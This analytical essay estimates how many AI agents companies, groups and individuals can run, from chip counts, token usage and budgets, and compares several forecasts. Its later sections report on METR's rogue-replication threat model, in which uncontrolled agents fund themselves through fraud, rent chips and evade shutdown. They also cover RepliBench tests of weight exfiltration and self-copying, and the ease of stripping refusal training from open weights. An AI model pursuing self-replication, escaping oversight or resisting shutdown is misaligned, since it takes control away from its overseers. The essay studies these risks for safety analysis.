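In October 2025, Epoch AI counted tokens instead of sessions to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. It estimated that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. At 5% to 30% of their rated speed, these chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. Each GPT-5 token probably took 100 to 600 billion operations, so the chips could process between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

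Usage data led to a similar estimate. ChatGPT handled around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for customers who use the models through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 19 trillion.

Epoch AI then used two methods to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. The first used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. The second used GPT-5, which needed 100,000 to a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, a workday takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens are enough for only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Its combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval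 from 400,000 to around 300 million.

This choice greatly changes the estimate for the agents in the developers' logs. They wrote an average of 67,000 tokens an hour, more than twice what a person thinks in an hour, so each agent counts as two people if we compare thinking speed. If we instead use the number of tokens the software tasks needed, the same agent does 4 to 40 minutes of a person's work in an hour. The second measure is better because it is based on finished work, but it covers only software tasks that GPT-5 could do.

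Older estimates of how many AI workers an actor could run divided its computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is itself uncertain, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day equal only about 100,000 workers. This assumes that an AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work. GPT-5 needs only about 1 to 5 trillion operations a second to produce tokens at the speed of human thought, 200 to 1,200 times fewer than the brain in this estimate.

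Epoch AI describes the brain-based result of 100,000 as around 500 times smaller than its own result of 7 million, but the ratio is only about 70. The article's abstract gives "tens of millions" of workers, which is also inconsistent with 7 million. Both figures would fit a total of about 50 million, so they may come from an earlier version of the calculation.

We can estimate the number of concurrent agents from the token counts. An average agent in the logs took in 840,000 fresh tokens an hour and wrote 67,000, or about 22 million a day if it runs continuously. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would therefore support about 870,000 agents, or 1.8 per H100-equivalent. This estimate is rough because it treats input and output tokens alike and ignores the computation needed to reread cached context, but it is close to the 1.4 agents per H200 in Nvidia's test.

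Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. If the same share were used for inference and each H100-equivalent in that share still ran 1.8 agents, the larger fleet could run about 1.4 million agents.

### Copies on the training cluster

*Counting AGIs* divides the available computing power by what one copy of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need, meaning a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can do. To find the available power, it assumes that a developer turns the chips that trained the model over to running it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had used this method for GPT-4:

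- Training took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ a second.
- One token takes about 10¹² operations, so the cluster can produce 3 million tokens a second.
- At 10 tokens a second per copy, it can run 300,000 copies.

The model's size cancels out of the calculation. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so in the time a cluster takes to train a model, it could run that model on three times as many tokens. Davidson's figures imply that GPT-4 was trained on 10 trillion tokens, and processing 30 trillion over the same 115 days is again 3 million tokens a second.

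A larger model doesn't mean fewer copies if the training cluster grows with it. Davidson assumed that each new GPT would have ten times as many weights and ten times as much training text. The cluster would then need 100 times the computing power, while each copy would need only 10 times as much, so the number of copies would rise tenfold with each generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. The method overestimates efficiency, because chips waste more of their arithmetic capacity during decode than during training.

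*Counting AGIs* also discusses two forecasts that use less arithmetic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, assuming that better algorithms would keep the cost per token steady as models improved. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

The chips in the training cluster may be the wrong ones to count. *Counting AGIs* defends counting them on the grounds that competing companies would need their own chips, and that a government with such a system would keep it on secured machines. Epoch AI's research suggests that developers do best to split computing power about equally between training and inference. If they do, a developer that stopped training could at most double the number of copies it runs.

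However, copies may not stay on the developer's chips for long. If the weights leak, people everywhere can run them, and a system that escaped human control might try to spread to other machines itself. By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, about nine times OpenAI's share. The training cluster is a sensible basis for counting agents in the first weeks of a closed model, but the world's stock is a better basis for an open-weight model from the start.

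### A million copies at fifty times human speed

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) projected that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by late 2027. He projected that the leading company would use 15% to 20% of them and devote 6% of its share, or around 1 million H100-equivalents, to running AIs that do research. He expected this compute to run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second.

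His detailed table lists 600,000 copies in the last quarter of 2027, each producing 430 tokens (about 320 words) a second. The headline figures imply 2.6 times as much total output, perhaps partly because they describe the end of the quarter, while the table covers all of it.

Dean's worked example shows why the number of copies means little without their speed. It uses 1,000 chips of a type he expected a leading company to design for itself, each with 17.8 TB of memory and 720 TB/s of bandwidth. The model has 10 trillion 4-bit weights.

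| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens a second, each | Tokens a second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip per set of weights, 440 sessions on each | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Ten chips per set of weights, 10 sessions on each set | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Running for speed makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output to about a fifteenth.

The example also assumes a large cache of 25 GB for each 20,000-token session. That is 1.25 MB per token, about 36 times what Kimi K2.6 needs with an 8-bit cache. With contexts of 100,000 tokens, only 88,000 copies would fit. If the company compressed its caches as tightly as Kimi's developers did, about 3 million would fit at that length, though they would run more slowly once arithmetic became the limit.

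The weakest assumption is about the model's size and ability. Dean supposed that during 2027, distillation and better algorithms would shrink the best model from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion while it improved from the level of a median human researcher to superintelligence. He says this part of the forecast depends far more on the AI 2027 scenario than his hardware projections do.

Dean's hardware projections have held up well so far. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, not far above the 15 million that Epoch AI counted. He expected the leading company to use 1 million on average that year, which is about the midpoint of OpenAI's growth from 386,000 to 1.7 million. He projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, which may be too low, because it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity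 is doubling every 7 months*.

### Why the totals differ so much

| Estimate | Hardware counted | Result | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by brain power | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | 100,000 workers | An AI needs as much computation as a brain |
| Davidson, in *Counting AGIs* | GPT-4's training cluster | 300,000 copies | Inference is as efficient as training |
| Dean | 6% of one company's chips, late 2027 | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed | A far better model is also five times smaller |
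| Epoch AI, combined | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | 7 million workers | A fixed number of tokens equals a day of work |
| Epoch AI, by thinking speed | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | 80 million workers | GPT-5's tokens are worth as much as a person's |
| Aschenbrenner, in *Counting AGIs* | Chips available when AGI arrives | 100 million human-equivalents | The cost per token stays flat |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | All chips shipped 2025–2027 | 33–171 million agents | Outsiders can estimate agents per chip for closed models |
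| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | All chips shipped 2025–2027 | 1.9 billion agents | Every chip runs a cheap model and has work |

The two forecasts nearly agree about hardware when their counts use the same units, which removes much of the disagreement. The 33 million GB300s inferred above perform as many 8-bit operations as 82 million H100s, about 170 times OpenAI's inference fleet in 2025. Dean projected 96 million H100 equivalents for the same three years.

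The three estimates are also close in sessions per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's tokens support 1.8 average agents, Dean's forecast gives about 1 copy, and the frontier estimate for 2027 gives 0.4 to 2.1. Some of this agreement is luck, because a GB300 runs agents much better than its 8-bit speed suggests, and Dean's copies generate more than 20 times as many tokens an hour as the agents in the logs. But the spread is roughly fivefold, compared with nearly 20,000-fold in the table.

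The remaining differences between the estimates come from the stock of chips, the choice of model and the conversion from sessions to people. Dean's million copies, running nonstop at 50 times human speed, would do as much thinking as 210 million full-time workers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) counts 6.8 million digital employees, then multiplies their output by 10 to 100 for code and documents, making them equivalent to 68 to 680 million people.

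Such a multiplier applies only to work limited by how fast a person can write. 01.me expects agents to be no faster than people in ordinary desktop software, where they have to navigate menus and wait for windows to load. It cites research in which agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people.

### What a cheaper model adds

Choosing a different model changes the worldwide agent count more than any plausible error in the number of chips would. By Stewart's figures, the same hardware runs 32 to 63 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on Claude Fable 5. If the figure for Fable is based on its selling price, part of that gap reflects Anthropic's profit margin rather than the computation the model needs.

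Quantization probably explains little of the gap. Epoch AI already assumed 4-bit inference for OpenAI's chips that support it, and other frontier laboratories have the same reason to use it. If those laboratories still stored their weights in 8 bits, switching to 4 would add 38% on the hypothetical server. The same increase would raise the world count from 33–171 million agents to 46–236 million.

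Distillation could raise the count more. On the same server, a student with a tenth of the weights and half the cache allowed 2.5 times as many sessions, and one with a fifth of the cache allowed 6.25 times as many. The first would raise the world count to between 83 and 428 million, and the second to between 206 million and 1.07 billion. These students would be weaker than the frontier models they replaced, and the count doesn't measure how much weaker.

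Dean's forecast also suggests that shrinking a model raises output by less than the reduction in size implies. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the AI model in his forecast shrinks fivefold and total output rises 3.7-fold, but the number of chips also rises 2.5-fold. Output per chip therefore rises only about 50%, partly because he assumes the company uses its hardware to run each copy faster.

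### What is left for agents

A laboratory can't give all its chips to agents without stopping everything else it does. Dean estimated how a leading company divides its computing power:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| AIs doing research | 1% | 4% | 6% |
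| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls these shares a best guess. His forecast for 2027 also depends on the company holding back its best models from customers, which would be a large change from selling as much inference as it can. Epoch AI's figure for inference at OpenAI in 2025 is 44%, well above the 30% that Dean assigns to customers for that year.

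AIs that do research get a small share of the chips because experiments need chips too, and each additional agent proposes more experiments. Beyond some point, using a chip to run another agent adds less to progress than using it to test an idea the existing agents have already had.

Laboratories also run models to generate training data, sometimes as agents that attempt tasks so that a later model can learn from the results. A count of running sessions should include these sessions, but a count of labour supplied to the economy should not, since nobody uses the work itself.

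OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they used 25% of the chips shipped through 2027, and 44% of that computing power went to inference, they could together run 3.6 to 19 million frontier agents, considerably fewer than the world estimate. If half of their inference went to ordinary chat, a share assumed here without data, they could run 1.8 to 9.4 million.

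The world total is higher than that, because Google and many smaller companies run agents on the other chips. The three companies' share may also rise. Dean expected OpenAI alone to go from 5% of the world's computing power at the end of 2024 to 20% in 2027.

### Whether chips or customers run out

Unless demand is high enough to fill the chips, the hardware limit is not a good estimate of how many agents actually run. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing faster than supply. In a shortage, a seller can raise prices, slow every session or turn customers away. Any agent it adds takes capacity from some other use.

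Supply is also growing quickly, with the world's capacity to run agents rising 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so both companies evidently expect enough demand to use more chips.

Goldman Sachs forecasts much slower growth in demand. Business Today's *AI agents are coming for every day tasks* reports the bank's estimate that token use will rise 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, or 2.2-fold a year, to about 120 quadrillion tokens a month. The bank still expects near-term chip shortages because a new factory takes around three years to build.

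The number of agents that 120 quadrillion tokens represents depends on whether the figure includes cached input. At the rates in the developers' logs, an agent that runs nonstop uses 14.5 billion tokens a month with cached input and 660 million without. The forecast therefore corresponds to about 8 million agents if it includes cached input and about 180 million if it doesn't. Even on frontier models, the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents, several times the lower estimate of demand in 2030. They would fall short of the higher estimate on frontier models, narrowly at the top of that range and by a factor of more than five at the bottom.

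If the lower figure is right, the shortage of 2026 could turn into the glut that Li and Bye consider possible. Idle chips would push prices down, which would make more jobs worth giving to an agent. Until buyers found those jobs, the budget formula would give a better count of agents than the hardware formula, even for the world as a whole.

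## Counting agents for an actor without its own data centers

A company, political group or individual without a data center has no chips to count but usually knows its budget, so the budget formula is the right one.

### What a budget buys

Suppose an agent makes 120 model calls an hour. At each call it rereads 50,000 tokens from the cache, takes in 1,000 new ones and writes 1,500. At round prices, assumed here for illustration, the hour costs $1.44:

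| Tokens in one agent-hour | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 output | $4.00 | $0.72 |
| 120,000 fresh input | $1.00 | $0.12 |
| 6 million from the cache | $0.10 | $0.60 |

A month has about 730 hours, so $10,000 a month is $13.70 an hour, which is enough to run 9 agents day and night. A budget of $1 million a month is enough to run about 950. If the agents worked only 40 hours a week, $10,000 a month would pay for about 40 at once.

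The average agent in the developers' logs generated fewer tokens than this one but took in far more. At the same prices it would cost $3.00 an hour, and $10,000 would run only 4 such agents. Output also varies a lot. The median call in those logs produced 214 tokens, while SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* gives a median of 413 for its replayed coding sessions, with one request in ten above 2,200. An estimate for a particular job should therefore start from that job's token counts.

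OpenAI gives its customers the same formula for calculating token charges. The next table applies it to the list prices of two closed OpenAI models and one open-weight model. The prices for GPT-6.2 Sol come from Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*, those for GPT-5.6 Luna from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, and those for the open-weight V4 Pro from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

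| Model | Output / fresh / cached, per million | Agent-hour in the example | Agents on $10,000 a month | Agents on $1 million a month | Agent-hour in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 / $2 / $0.10 | $2.64 | 5 | 519 | $4.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak hours | $3.96 / $1.32 / $0.044 | $1.14 | 12 | 1,207 | $2.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $1.98 / $0.66 / $0.022 | $0.57 | 24 | 2,413 | $1.10 |
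| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.20 / $0.20 / $0.02 | $0.36 | 38 | 3,805 | $0.63 |

OpenAI's best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs four times as much as Sol for every type of token, so $10,000 a month would run only one agent on it. Luna is a closed model, but it is cheaper than the open-weight model. Woolf points out that Luna would have lost to V4 Pro in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost per task before its 80% price cut.

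The table assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. It also leaves out surcharges. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Pricing* lists cache writes at 25% more than ordinary input. For long contexts, it lists input at double the usual price and output at 50% more. If the cache-write surcharge applied to Sol, an agent like those in the logs would cost about 10% more.

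A fleet that fits the budget one month may not fit it the next. At DeepSeek's May 2026 prices for V4 Pro, the example agent would have cost 23 cents an hour, a fifth of the later peak price. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon doubled in price on 1 December, when an introductory offer ended, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). An open-weight model gives the buyer a choice of sellers, whose prices also differ. Doubleword charges the same as DeepSeek's peak rate for V4 Pro's output and fresh input but three times as much for cached tokens, which raises the example agent's cost to $1.65 an hour. It also offers half-price processing within 24 hours, but this is of little use to an agent that needs each answer before making its next call.

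Some published counts leave out input tokens. 01.me puts the monthly cost of a digital employee at $691 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and $24 on DeepSeek V3.2. Dividing these costs by the output prices it lists gives about 57 million tokens a month in both cases, so it seems to have counted only output. For an agent like those in the logs, output is 16% of the cost on Sol, so a count of agents based on output alone would be about six times too high.

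### Buying, renting or owning

An actor that wants to run an open-weight model can buy tokens, rent chips or buy its own chips. The cheapest option depends on how many agents the actor keeps running.

At the rent assumed earlier, $4 an hour per B300 chip, an eight-chip server that can hold DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $32 an hour, or about $23,400 a month. At DeepSeek's peak price, $32 pays for 28 example agents for an hour. Renting is therefore cheaper if the server runs more than 28 agents on average during the hours it is rented, or more than 56 if the alternative is DeepSeek's off-peak price.

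Those 28 agents are only 7% of the 384 sessions that the *AgentX* tests ran on such a server, but those sessions included pauses and had no speed target. A more cautious estimate of capacity would be 100 agents working without a break. The server would then have to be 28% full to cost less than the peak price, and a full server would cost 32 cents per agent-hour.

With $1 million a month, an actor could rent 42 such servers and run 4,200 agents, about 3.5 times as many as it could run by spending the same money on tokens. With $10,000, it could rent one server for 43% of the month, and would probably do better to buy tokens.

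Someone who owns a server pays for it whether or not agents are running. If the server costs $500,000 and lasts four years, it costs about $14 an hour. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of a one-gigawatt data center, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that share, the full cost would be about $24 an hour. A small owner would probably pay more for everything besides the server.

| Route | Cost | When it is cheapest |
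|---|---|---|
| Buying tokens | $1.14 per agent-hour | The fleet averages fewer than 28 agents |
| Renting a server | $32 an hour, only when needed | More than 28 agents, less than 74% of the time |
| Owning a server | $24 an hour, used or not | More than 28 agents, more than 74% of the time |

These thresholds change with prices. If rents doubled, an actor would need twice as many agents to break even on renting. The comparison also leaves out the salaries of the engineers who keep a server running, which could easily exceed the cost of the chips for an actor with only one or two servers. Few actors have enough work to keep 100 agents busy around the clock, so many will buy tokens even when a fully used server would be cheaper.

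### One graphics card

For a single person, owning hardware may mean owning a gaming computer. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, has 32 GB of memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models described earlier, takes up about 14 GB. Based on its published design, its cache should take about 25 KB per token at 16 bits, or 2.5 GB for a 100,000-token context. About seven sessions of that length would fit in the remaining 18 GB.

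When the model came out in August 2025, Nvidia reported speeds of up to 256 tokens a second on this card. Seven agents that wrote as much as those in the logs would produce 469,000 tokens an hour, which the card could generate in about half an hour at that speed. It would also have to process their fresh input. Agents like the one in the price example write more, so the card could run only five of them unless it generated text for several at once. Nvidia's figure is a maximum, and long contexts would slow the card down.

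If the whole computer costs $4,000, lasts three years and draws 800 watts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, it costs about 27 cents an hour. Split among seven agents, that is 4 cents an hour each, a ninth of the price of an hour on Luna. But Luna is a much stronger model, so the comparison is useful only for work the small model can do.

Larger home computers are harder to justify. In June 2026, The AI Bench, an anonymous hardware site, described an $8,500 machine with two cards that can run a model with 122 billion weights. Even with free electricity, the machine would take about 42 months to pay for itself against a $200 monthly subscription, and the subscription includes better models.

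### How long capability takes to arrive

An actor without a laboratory gets each new ability later if it relies on open-weight models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap of 8 points was similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was about three months, so open models have not clearly been catching up.

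Individual models can be further behind than the average. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier, though the scores' uncertainty ranges overlap.

The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about 7 months for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photos. For ordinary commercial work, the length of the lag may matter less than whether the model is good enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow, while almost nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work.

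Small models take longer to match the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card then priced under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. On graduate-level science questions, for example, gpt-oss-20b scored 62%, the same as OpenAI's o1-mini 11 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights from the South Korean company LG, scored 74%, one point below o1, which was seven months older. Epoch AI had published no newer estimate for consumer cards by the end of October 2026.

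Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, an enthusiast predicted that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called the prediction conservative. GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model from June 2026 that was months behind the frontier when it came out. If the prediction is right, models that run on the card will have taken nearly two years to match the frontier, which also suggests a longer lag.

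Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier on long tasks than on short ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short cyber exercises and on "ranges", simulated networks in which an agent must complete a chain of steps. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well on the short exercises as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. On a 32-step range, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5 and had come out seven months before DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on the short exercises and nearly seven on the range.

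AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell from the results whether a model stopped because it lacked the technical skill for one step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. But an actor who picks a cheap model by its scores on short tests would overestimate how well it does on a long job.

### Who gains from cheaper agents

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that cheaper computing has two effects. An access effect lets more actors afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect gives every actor better performance from the computing power it already has. The largest investors therefore tend to reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and other actors reach them later.

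Their argument is mainly about training models, but it carries over to running agents. Suppose an agent-hour becomes ten times cheaper, which is the upper end of the yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues found for benchmark costs. On the prices in the first example:

| Monthly budget | Agents before | Agents after |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 9 | 95 |
| $1 million | 950 | 9,500 |

The larger actor still has 100 times as many agents, and its lead has grown from about 940 agents to 9,400. Whether the smaller actor is better off depends on what it uses its agents for. If 50 agents are enough to do some harm, the fall in price means the smaller actor can now afford to do it, and the size of the larger fleet matters only if that fleet can prevent the harm. In a contest where the larger fleet wins, such as trading on the same market, the smaller actor has gained nothing.

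Pilz and his coauthors suggest that a developer that discovers a dangerous ability first could use the delay to warn others and help build defences before the ability spreads. Four to seven months is not much time for that, especially if thousands of organisations must update their software. The advantage also disappears if someone steals the leading model or if its developer doesn't notice what the model can do.

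The performance effect may be weaker for tasks where more ability stops being useful. Once a model can write a convincing product review, for example, a better model adds little. For such tasks, the large actor's lead gradually loses value and access matters more.

### The task decides the model

Running fake social media accounts is one of these tasks. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder et al., *Science*, 2026) describes how large numbers of coordinated AI personas could infiltrate online communities and create a false impression of public agreement. The article does not measure the effect of a real campaign.

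An account that posts 20 times a day at 100 tokens a post writes only 2,000 tokens a day. In one hour, the example agent writes a day's posts for 90 such accounts. Reading other people's posts takes more tokens, but the price of the model is still unlikely to limit such a campaign, since a small model on a home computer could produce the text. It matters more whether platforms detect the accounts and whether anybody believes them.

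Being able to afford more runs may not help an actor complete a long intrusion into a computer network. AISI estimates that its 32-step cyber range would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run using the full 100 million tokens allowed per attempt cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. An actor could afford 71 V4 Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs wouldn't help if none of them got past the difficult step.

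The DeepSeek figure is also out of date. At the later peak price, 100 million tokens would cost at least $4.40, even if all of them came from the cache.

On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 98% less. That saving applies only to those tasks, and easy tasks are more likely to be among them.

An open model can do some jobs between these extremes, but at a considerable cost. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes reached users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000, as much as running the example agent for 29 days. An ordinary criminal group could afford that, but it is far more than a fake account costs.

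AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

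### Agents that pay for their own computing

A budget normally comes from a person or an organisation. In principle, an agent could also earn the money that keeps it running, and use any surplus to run more copies. To support itself, it would have to earn at least its running cost on average. For the example agent, that cost is $1,051 a month, but it would be about $830 on V4 Pro at peak prices and about $234 on a full rented server.

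Ordinary paid work may not bring in much more. If anyone can run the same model for $1.44 an hour, competition should push the price of its work down towards that figure. An agent without an owner would have the same costs as its competitors and would find it harder to sign contracts or open bank accounts. It would do better than them only if it took income they refuse, such as the proceeds of crime, or if it didn't pay for its chips.

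*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, therefore pays particular attention to crime. It considers whether AI agents outside human control could get money, buy or rent chips and avoid being shut down, and finds no decisive barrier at any of these steps. It estimates that capturing 5% of the market for one type of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

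Such an income would limit the population as well as start it. Because the agents compete with each other for the same victims or customers,

*largest number of agents = total yearly income ÷ yearly cost of one agent*

With $100 million a year, the agents could keep about 7,900 copies running at $1.44 an hour each, or about 36,000 at 32 cents. Cheaper inference raises the number of copies a given income can support. It also lowers the income from legal work, since human competitors can use the same cheap models.

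METR analyzed what a sufficiently capable agent could do, but did not claim that models were capable enough in 2024. AISI tested some of the necessary skills in *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), which has 86 tasks in 20 groups, covering obtaining resources, copying model weights, installing the model on new computers and keeping it there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than 50% chance of completing a task at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks.

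The models could rent computers from cloud providers and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably. The researchers concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat of replicating itself. AISI later reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

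These scores measure separate skills, but an agent replicating in the real world would need all of them in succession while other people tried to stop it. If it had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four 13% of the time. None of these tests required an agent to earn enough to cover its costs for months, so they don't show whether one could. A large model also needs a whole server, which limits where it can run. A distilled model that fits on a graphics card could run in far more places, but would probably be worse at earning money.

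### Which limits still bind

The seller of a closed model decides who can use it, so being able to pay doesn't guarantee access. OpenAI requires approval for some versions of its models, including those for advanced cyber work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, according to TecAdmin. It costs the same, but Anthropic sells it only to verified organisations and some corporate customers.

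Sellers also limit the number of simultaneous requests. In May 2026, DeepSeek allowed 500 for V4 Pro and 2,500 for its smaller V4 Flash. The agents in the logs were generating for about 41% of their working time, so 500 simultaneous requests would serve roughly 1,200 agents. That is about the number that $1 million a month buys at peak prices, so a customer with a larger budget would reach the limit before spending it all.

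None of these restrictions works once a person has downloaded the weights. AISI explains that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access to the model. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied after being asked again a few times. The developer also can't withdraw a downloaded model, so legitimate companies that depend on it and criminals can both keep using it.

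| Limit | Buying tokens | Renting chips for an open model | Owning hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans and monitoring by the model's seller | yes | no | no |
| Identity checks | by the model's seller | by the cloud provider | only when buying the hardware |
| Price rises and retired models | yes | rents can rise | no |
| Chip scarcity | higher prices, request limits | higher rents, waiting lists | when buying |
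| Export controls | no direct effect | depends on where the chips are | when buying |

An actor that has downloaded the weights of V4 Pro still needs a server that can hold them, and a cloud provider that rents one out can close the actor's account. Epoch AI expects the chip shortage to raise the price of the best models and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is still outside the frontier laboratories, but Epoch AI expects that these laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years. Actors that rent servers could then face more competition for them.

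Export controls restrict countries more than individuals. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI estimates that, despite the controls, smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. At the 1.8 agents per H100-equivalent calculated earlier for OpenAI, 660,000 H100-equivalents could run about 1.2 million agents.

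These controls have little effect on the smallest actors. Someone who already owns a gaming computer can run a small model on it without further permission. The graphics card's 32 GB of memory limits both the size of the model and the number of agents.

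## From running sessions to unsupervised work

The hardware and budget formulas give the number of sessions an actor can run, regardless of what those sessions accomplish. Fewer agents can do useful work unsupervised, because their mistakes add up over long jobs and agents on a shared project interfere with each other. People also have to check the results, which can cost more than the computing.

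### How mistakes add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, it has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of completing 100 steps. Real agents often do better because they can notice a mistake and repair it. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, its chance of completing *n* steps is

*success = (1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))ⁿ*

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
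|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent's ability to repair its mistakes is very important on long jobs, but it depends on feedback. A coding agent can run its program and see it crash, but an agent that misunderstands what its owner wanted may get no error message.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every job, but measurements by METR suggest that they aren't. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. If mistakes came at a constant rate, a model's 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8).

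The measured gaps between 50% and 80% horizons are wider than a constant error rate would produce. In March 2025, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 59 minutes for 50% success and about 15 minutes for 80%, a ratio of four. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, late that year, were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. At a constant error rate, a model with that 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. Opus 4.5 must therefore have failed many fairly short tasks, probably because they contained something it couldn't do, in which case trying again would help little.

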